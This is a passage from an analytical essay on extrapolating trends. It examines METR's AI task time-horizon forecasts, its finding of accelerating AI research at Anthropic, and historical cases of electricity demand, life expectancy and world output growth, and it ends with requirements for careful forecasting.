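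Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The best systems then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The few systems released since 2024 suggested faster doubling, about every four months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and compared several versions of the trend. The last column of the table below extends each version to the end of 2026, starting from the 4.8-hour horizon METR first estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

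| AI systems included | Tasks | Doubling time (days) | Horizon at end of 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | old set | 196 | 20 |
| Since 2023 | old set | 165 | 26 |
| Since 2023 | new set | 131 | 40 |
| Since 2024 | old set | 109 | 61 |
| Since 2024 | new set | 89 | 108 |

The forecasts for a date less than a year away differ more than fivefold. Most of the difference comes from the starting date, and some comes from the tasks. On the new set of tasks, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by about 55%, which made recent progress look faster.

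### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. She describes how they turned out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The longer trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra knew that the recent trend might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

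In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic had released it two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but on the longer trend, the rise in horizon between the two models would have taken more than eight months. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

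The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and so included the 6.3 or so hours that the longer trend implied for February. Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, AI systems would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

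By May, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some AI abilities were still growing exponentially. If the horizon kept doubling every 109 days, as it had on METR's old tasks since 2024, it would reach about 60 hours by the end of 2026. That is three times what the longer trend implied and well above Cotra's original 80th percentile, but below her revised guess.

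The recent trend gave the better forecast here. It implied 8 or 9 hours for February, closer to the estimate of 12 than the longer trend's 6.3. But a one-year forecast depends mainly on how fast the horizon is growing now, and recent data are the best guide to that. A forecast for 2050 depends much more on how the pace will change, and one year in which the faster trend continued is little evidence about that.

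The "recent" period was also not short by Christiano's measure. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is six and a half doublings. In the four years before that, it doubled six to nine times, depending on whether GPT-2 could manage half-second or three-second tasks. So the last three years contained almost half of the doublings on record. By comparison, the slow period of world growth since 1970 contains only about two and a half doublings.

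The case also doesn't favour extrapolating the recent trend over Christiano's own method. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Anyone who assumed the doubling time would keep shrinking, as Christiano did for world output, would also have expected faster growth in 2026. The method that failed averaged the whole record and assumed a constant pace, which neither Christiano nor most of his critics recommend for world output.

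### What a doubling of the horizon measures

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine this relationship and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system that could do some tasks of those lengths could soon do most of them. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

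So part of the speed-up since 2023 came from horizons passing through the easy stretch. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's original horizons. The trend may therefore track ability quite well even if the hours attached to it are misleading. They warn that the relationship could bend again for tasks longer than about a day, where there are hardly any data.

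Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

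Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If horizons double every four months, it only shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

Errors that grow with task length matter more, because they change the doubling time. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 5 minutes to 320 in two years, which is six doublings of four months each. If the times for the longest tasks are double the correct values, the horizon actually rose to 160 minutes, and each doubling took almost five months. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Barry suspects that many of the longest times are too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. ErnestScribbler suggests that the opposite may have happened, with stronger people attempting the harder tasks and making them look too short, but could not test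 this without more data from METR.

The estimates for the latest systems are also sensitive to technical choices. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Leaving out the tasks METR had published lowered the estimate to about 7 hours.

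Defining the time horizon differently can change how fast it doubles. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI is more reliable than the people METR hired. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Others think METR's measure greatly overstates what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI performance on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own researchers agree that results differ greatly between kinds of work. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter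 than for software.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay any given horizon by about 20 months, at one doubling every four months, but would not change the doubling time. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but if this continues, the trend on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to AI's usefulness. The November update also suggests that the trend could be a poor guide. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful.

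### Four curves through the same data

Even if the measurements are right, the forecast depends on which curve is fitted to them. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four curves to METR's data. They fit past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows the average date at which each curve reaches a horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals for the 125-year dates.

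| Shape | One month | 125 years | Interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Flexible (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | – |

Moss calls the exponential curve "linear" because it is a straight line when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. It reaches a one-month horizon ten months later than the quadratic curve does, and a 125-year horizon two and a half years later. The intervals do not include the uncertainty about which curve is correct, because each is calculated as if its own curve were correct.

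A METR researcher replied that the other curves would probably fit the data from before 2023 badly. Moss then added the older data and still found little difference in how well the curves fit, although the older data introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss also tried a hyperbolic curve, but the data didn't help estimate when it would reach infinity, since the estimate barely moved from Moss's starting assumption.

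METR reaches a firmer conclusion. It reports that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, and it rejects an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing. The evidence against a hyperbolic curve was reasonable when METR published it, but progress has since sped up. The lack of a slowdown is weak evidence against an S-curve, which looks exponential until it gets fairly close to its ceiling.

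An infinite horizon is less absurd than infinite output, because it would mean only that a system could complete tasks of any length at least half the time. Cotra suggests this could happen because people usually divide very long projects into shorter pieces. An AI that could reliably do two-week tasks might then make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing the others. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a large project also need a sense of the whole. But if it works even partly, each doubling should eventually become easier than the last.

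This possibility strongly affects the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its model includes a number for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Kwa reports that changing this number alone can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the horizon was 5 hours at the start of 2026, the next doubling takes four months, and the target is 125 working years, or about 250,000 hours. Reaching the target requires between 15 and 16 doublings.

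| Each doubling takes | First three doublings (months) | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 10.8 | 2028 |
| The same time | 12.0 | 2031 |
| 10% more time | 13.2 | 2037 |
| 15% more time | 13.9 | 2043 |

Although the forecasts for the target differ by 15 years, the times for the first three doublings differ by only three months. Horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so nobody could tell these cases apart after a year. Cotra's experience in 2026 therefore barely helps us choose between them, even though it favoured a four-month doubling time over a seven-month one.

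### Extrapolating from one year of faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raised the same problem in November 2026. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), METR found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, measured by an internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR thought that AI's help with research was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing.

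Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up much more than twofold. AI improves through better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods improved faster, they must have improved two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so this speed-up needs about four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises her estimate to around ten times because faster progress has also used up easy discoveries sooner. In what she calls the "naive extrapolation", such gains keep compounding and lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year.

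Cotra says that the tenfold figure is very uncertain. Her own argument also suggests that the acceleration could fade, because improvements get harder to find while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. She had not seen the confidential version of METR's report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

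The size and cause of the speed-up are also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and says METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused most of the gain. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports that the published data also fit a single large jump, when Anthropic introduced a bigger type of model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Garfinkel and Christiano's dispute over whether growth rose in a jump or continuously is a larger version of this disagreement.

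Even if the pace of progress had exactly doubled, that would not show that it will keep increasing. If progress stays at twice the old pace, three years will bring as much as six did before. If the pace doubles again each year, three years will bring as much as fourteen did. The two cases are identical in the first year, so a year of data can't distinguish them. The extrapolation to superintelligence therefore rests on the argument that better AI will keep speeding up research, and the year of data mainly makes that argument more credible.

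### How other forecasts turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their own scenario of rapid acceleration had predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. The actual pace was therefore slower than their scenario predicted but faster than the long average implied.

Forecasters underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd estimates that events they expected within six months took six to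 18 months. They may have done well partly because they could see unreleased models, much as Moore knew about chips that Fairchild had not yet sold.

These errors are not independent, because a single speed-up made nearly all the cautious forecasts wrong. The scoring is good evidence that forecasters reacted too slowly to faster progress in 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't show that they will be too slow again. In March 2025, Todd published figures for what a continuation of the trend would mean by the end of 2026. Many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype, but he now thinks those figures were also too cautious.

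## How other long trends have fared, and what careful extrapolation requires

The record of AI task lengths is only seven years old, while the rival forecasts of economic growth rest on much longer records. People naturally trust older trends more. Many forecasters extended the long trends in American electricity demand and record life expectancy, and enough time has passed to see how those forecasts turned out.

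### Electricity demand after 1973

American electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, a pace that doubles it every ten years, but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. These figures come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report on nuclear power by the US Office of Technology Assessment. Most utilities in the early 1970s extended the trend line without considering economic growth or electricity prices.

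The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, has published electricity demand forecasts every year since 1974. On a graph, the early forecasts fan out above actual demand. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, compared them with forecasts from simple statistical models to ask whether the industry should have foreseen the slowdown in demand growth. The table shows some of NERC's forecasts and the ten-year rise each implies. The forecasts come from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1994), a brief by NREL, an American government laboratory.

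| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 58% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |

Building power plants for demand growth that didn't happen was expensive. Utilities cancelled over 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, after spending almost $10 billion at the 26 costliest sites. Generating capacity exceeded peak demand by about 21% in 1973 and 33% in 1982. But the forecasts only partly explain the cancellations, because the real cost of nuclear plants also rose more than fivefold.

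The old trend had depended on cheap power. Real electricity prices fell for twenty years, then rose by about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982. *NERC summary load forecasts*, an industry study of the forecasts made from 1974 to 1983, suggests that forecasters did not foresee the economic slowdown and either expected the higher prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them.

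A longer record would have helped a little. According to the National Academies, electricity use grew by 15.5% a year from 1902 to 1912 and by 10.8% from 1912 to 1920. *Demand Growth and the New Normal* (Faruqui and Shultz, 2012) reports growth of nearly 10% a year in the 1950s. The doubling time had already lengthened from about seven years in the 1950s to ten in the 1960s. If that change is extended, as Christiano does for world output, the next doubling would take about 14 years, which means growth of 5% a year. That forecast is better than 7%, but still almost twice the actual rate.

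Once the industry had adjusted to slow growth, it made the opposite mistake and underestimated demand. Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* reports that NERC was still forecasting 1.9% annual growth after a decade of considerably faster growth. By 2012, growth had dropped below 1%.

### Life expectancy and its broken ceilings

The trend in life expectancy was older and much steadier. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, tracked women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest in each year since 1840. This record rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan, at a nearly constant 0.243 years per year.

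Experts had repeatedly said this rise was about to end. In 1928, the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. Women in New Zealand had already passed that figure, but Dublin did not have their data. In 1990, Jay Olshansky and two colleagues argued that a 50-year-old should not expect more than 35 further years without a breakthrough in slowing ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. On average, life expectancy passed such limits five years after they were published.

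James Vaupel told the Los Angeles Times, in *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, that the increase in record life expectancy had been "so linear it's likely to continue". If it did, the record would reach 100 in about six decades. The same trend implied a record of about 91 by 2025. Japanese women still ranked first that year, but their life expectancy was 87.33, according to Japan Today's *Japanese women lead world in life expectancy for 41st straight year*. They had gained roughly two and a half years since 2000 instead of the projected six. The pandemic may explain part of the difference.

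These figures combine the death rates of people of all ages in a single year. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead examines cohorts, groups of people born in the same year, in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, each cohort born from 1900 to 1938 lived about 0.46 years longer than the one before. For cohorts born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a reduction of 37 to 52%. If the old trend had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but none of the six methods predicts that for any cohort up to 2000.

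More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five. Earlier cohorts gained much because far fewer young children died, but child mortality is now so low that further declines can add little. This part of the slowdown has already happened, so it does not depend on the forecasts. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as Andrade and colleagues expect, gains in Switzerland, their main example, would average 0.32 years per cohort, still well below the earlier pace.

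Oeppen and Vaupel knew that the source of the gains in life expectancy had changed. Before 1950, most came from better survival among younger people, and later gains came mainly from better survival after 65. They saw this as a sign that progress would continue. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, from France's national institute for demographic research, argues instead that the straight line hides phases with different rates. In that account, progress against heart disease raised life expectancy more slowly than progress against infections had.

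### How much a trend's age is worth

Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a trend except that it has lasted for a time T, and assumes that the present is equally likely to be at any point in its life. The chance that it will last for at least a further time t is then

T / (T + t)

A trend that has lasted 160 years has an 86% chance of lasting another 25. A trend's age is therefore evidence that it will continue, and Vaupel's confidence was reasonable on that basis alone. But the chance depends on how the forecaster measures age. If the long acceleration of world output began in 10,000 BCE, it would have a 99% chance of lasting another 75 years. Measured in doublings, it has lasted about 15, and it would have a 71% chance of lasting the six or so more needed to reach explosive growth at a scale exponent of 0.55. Steady growth of income per person in the richest countries, which is about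 120 years old, has a 62% chance of lasting another 75 years.

The calculation also doesn't account for recent changes in growth. A utility that used it in 1980 would have treated seven years of slow growth as part of a long trend of strong growth.

### Assuming that growth will fade

Forecasters can hedge between continuing a trend and declaring it over by damping it, which means assuming that each period's growth will be a fixed fraction of the previous period's. If the last yearly gain was b and the fraction is φ, the total gain over the next h years is

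b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

If φ is 0.9, each year's gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, and all future gains add up to only nine times the last observed gain.

Damped trends have generally beaten undamped ones in forecasting competitions, in which researchers test many methods on withheld data. The M3 competition, which Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000, tested 24 methods on 3,003 economic, financial and demographic series. A standard method that extended trends unchanged had an average error of about 14.6%, compared with 13.6% for its damped version, a modest but useful improvement. However, the forecasts reached only 18 months ahead for monthly data, two years for quarterly data and six years for yearly data.

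Damping growth by a tenth each year would have improved the electricity forecast. Starting from 7.1% growth in 1972, it gives average growth of about 4.2% over the next ten years, much closer to the actual 2.6%. It would have made the life expectancy forecast much less accurate. The record life expectancy for women was 73 years in 1950, according to *National Life Expectancy Lags Behind Benchmark Progress and the Role of Smoking*. The damped trend would never have exceeded about 75, while the straight line predicted 85 for 2000, which was almost exactly right.

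The competitions provide little guidance for a forecast to 2100, because a method can do well over six years even if its assumption about the distant future is badly wrong. Suppose world growth starts at 3.1% a year and the rate falls by 2% of itself each year. After ten years, output is 1.31 times its present level, compared with 1.36 times under steady growth. After 75 years, it is 3.2 times, compared with 9.9 times.

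### Which past cases count as similar

Using electricity and life expectancy to judge economic growth is an outside view, a forecast based on the statistics of past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that such comparisons can improve forecasts. Roodman cited their work in his discussion with Garfinkel to defend simple growth models, saying the benefit holds at least for the immediate future. He also warned against dividing forecasts too strictly into inside and outside views. The hyperbolic equation, Hanson's growth modes and a forecast based on the growth of bacteria could all count as outside views.

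The choice of cases can decide the result. Several past predictions that growth would stay within its familiar range failed badly, which favours Christiano. But the 1960 population forecast, based on a hyperbolic curve fitted to human history, also failed, and that supports his critics.

A better reference class contains cases where similar forces drove and limited growth, but such classes are small. If half of the cases in a class ended in acceleration, the standard error of that proportion is 16 percentage points with ten independent cases and 35 points with two. A forecaster must therefore choose between many loosely related cases and a few close ones, which is similar to choosing between old and recent data. The class must also include failures, unlike the technology-cost test, which left out technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen.

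An essay from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes the same problem for a single country that grew by 2% a year for a long time but by 6% a year in the last decade. A forecaster could extend either rate or an average of the two. The essay recommends asking why growth rose, since the country might be catching up with richer ones, benefiting from a temporary cause or undergoing a fundamental change. This is good advice for world output too, because neither the length nor the recency of a trend explains why growth rose.

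### Whether the pattern would survive a different history

Stuart Armstrong proposed another check, which he called "counterfactual resiliency". If a model of some period of history gives a kind of event no causal role, then changing events of that kind should not break the pattern the model describes. A forecaster can therefore imagine plausible changes to those events and ask whether the pattern would still have appeared.

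Armstrong applied this to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's curve of accelerating change, which includes the evolution of life on Earth. That history contains meteor impacts and other disasters, so a few more should not matter if the curve describes a real regularity. A reader complained that Armstrong had been much gentler with Moore's law. Armstrong replied that past economic disasters seemed to have left Moore's law intact, but he thought a worldwide communist takeover might have broken it, so perhaps the law should include the condition "in a market economy".

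The test would have exposed the weakness of the electricity forecasts. The trend line left out prices, but even in 1970 it was implausible that demand would grow equally fast whatever power cost. Life expectancy did much better. The cohorts born between 1900 and 1938 lived through influenza and world wars, yet their gains hardly slowed. The gains did slow later, because child deaths had become rare. A trend can therefore survive imagined disasters and still slow when whatever sustained it runs out.

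The long acceleration of output would probably have survived a worse Black Death, which in Roodman's model would only have delayed it. But if richer families had started having fewer children in 1500, the acceleration might have ended before the Industrial Revolution. The steady growth of the richest countries was also vulnerable. By the estimate Davidson cites, American growth per person would have been only 1.2 to 1.6%, rather than 2%, without the better use of talent. These judgements depend on prior beliefs about the causes of growth, so testing trends against such alternatives mainly helps to reveal assumptions.

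### Requirements for a careful forecast

A forecaster should begin by writing down the rival curves and the value each gives for the date that matters. In the late 1970s, a utility could have expected demand to double in ten years if it extrapolated the old trend, or to rise by 29% if it extrapolated the pace since 1973. Comparing the two figures would have shown how much its building programme depended on the choice of trend.

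Forecasters should then test the method on data that was not used to fit it. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their six methods on cohorts born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans were already known. In the leading countries, all five were off by 0.4 to 2.4 years on average, and some consistently predicted lifespans that were too short. These errors were 13% to 79% as large as the shortfall that the same methods predict for later cohorts. Past bias could therefore explain most of the slowdown predicted by the worst method, but very little of that predicted by the best. The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it would have seemed without this test.

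Forecasters also need to say what keeps the trend going and what would stop it. Cheap power and falling child mortality could both be measured, and separate data showed the change in each. But a trend may continue for some time after its cause changes. Record life expectancy kept rising for decades after the main source of its gains had changed.

Forecast ranges should be wider for more distant years. In the 1950s, the United Nations forecast world electricity demand for 1975 and 2000. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that the forecast for 1975 was 7% too low and the one for 2000 was almost 49% too high. NERC gave an 80% chance that peak demand would grow by between 0.7 and 2.9% a year from 1991 to 2001. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, found this confidence hard to justify, because growth at the 4% rate that NERC had forecast a decade earlier would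 have put demand outside the range.

Finally, a forecaster should name in advance an observation that would change the forecast. According to Hudson, the utilities lowered their forecasts every year from 1977 to 1987. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of ten cuts in a row would have been about one in a thousand. A rule to abandon the old trend after three or four cuts would have spared the utilities years of gradual revisions.

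### Applying the requirements to Christiano's forecast

Christiano's list of doublings allows a test of his forecast against steady growth, the alternative he left out. Each forecast in the table uses only the doublings completed by its date. The "shrinking" forecast multiplies the latest doubling time by the average factor by which it has changed so far, and the "steady" forecast repeats the latest doubling time.

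| Forecast made in | Shrinking forecast (years) | Steady forecast (years) | Actual next doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1570 | 360 | 600 | 200 |
| 1765 | 89 | 200 | 100 |
| 1860 | 46 | 100 | 40 |
| 1900 | 18 | 40 | 40 |
| 1940 | 21 | 40 | 20 |
| 1960 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 1975 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| 1995 | 12 | 20 | 20 |

The shrinking forecast was clearly better four times and the steady forecast three times, while in 1960 they were about equally wrong. This is respectable support for Christiano's method over the whole period, although the early figures are reconstructions that nobody had at the time. But the method failed badly in 1975, when its forecast, if continued, implied infinite output in 1993. The economy didn't complete its next doubling until 1995.

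His forecast is weakest on causes. Rising output no longer drives population growth, and his 2017 list contains no evidence that AI or anything else will replace that link. His range of 20 to 80 years allows for a late acceleration, but the forecast also needs a separate probability that growth never accelerates.

He also didn't say what observation would count against his view. With a scale exponent of 0.55 and growth now at 3.1%, world growth should reach about 4.5% after the next doubling, around 2045. If output has doubled by then but growth is still 3%, extending the old curve would be very hard to defend. A forecast that relies on AI should have an earlier test, such as whether growth in the richest countries rises as machines take over more research.

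### Applying them to the recent trend

The recent trend can be extrapolated in several ways, and each needs a separate test. The forecast that Christiano criticized assumes that growth will keep slowing. Doubling times had lengthened from 15 years to 20, so in 1995 this forecast would have put the next doubling at about 27 years. It took 20, as a forecast of steady growth would have predicted. Jones and colleagues tested a third version, equal yearly increases, more thoroughly using American productivity, but only for forecasts ten years ahead.

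Forecasters of steady economic growth can see that population growth, which supplies new researchers, is slowing, much as electricity forecasters could see that prices had stopped falling. The slowdown is a less immediate threat to their forecasts, because countries can still train a larger share of their people as researchers. AI could also raise growth. A forecaster who expects 2% growth per person until 2100 should explain why these effects will roughly cancel out.

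The usual ranges for this forecast are probably too narrow far into the future. The United Nations overestimated the growth of electricity demand between 1975 and 2000 by almost two percentage points a year. If a forecast of 3.1% world growth a year were wrong by two points in either direction, output after 75 years could be anywhere from 2.3 to 42 times its present level. Even this range excludes explosive growth, whose probability needs to be estimated separately.

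Growth per person in the richest countries would provide a clear test of whether the 2% trend had ended. If growth varies from year to year as much as in the earlier example of a structural break, a ten-year average has a typical error of about 0.6 points. An average above 3.3% or below 0.7% would then be strong evidence that it had. Christiano's side could also use the upper threshold, since the richest countries would have to exceed it early in his schedule.
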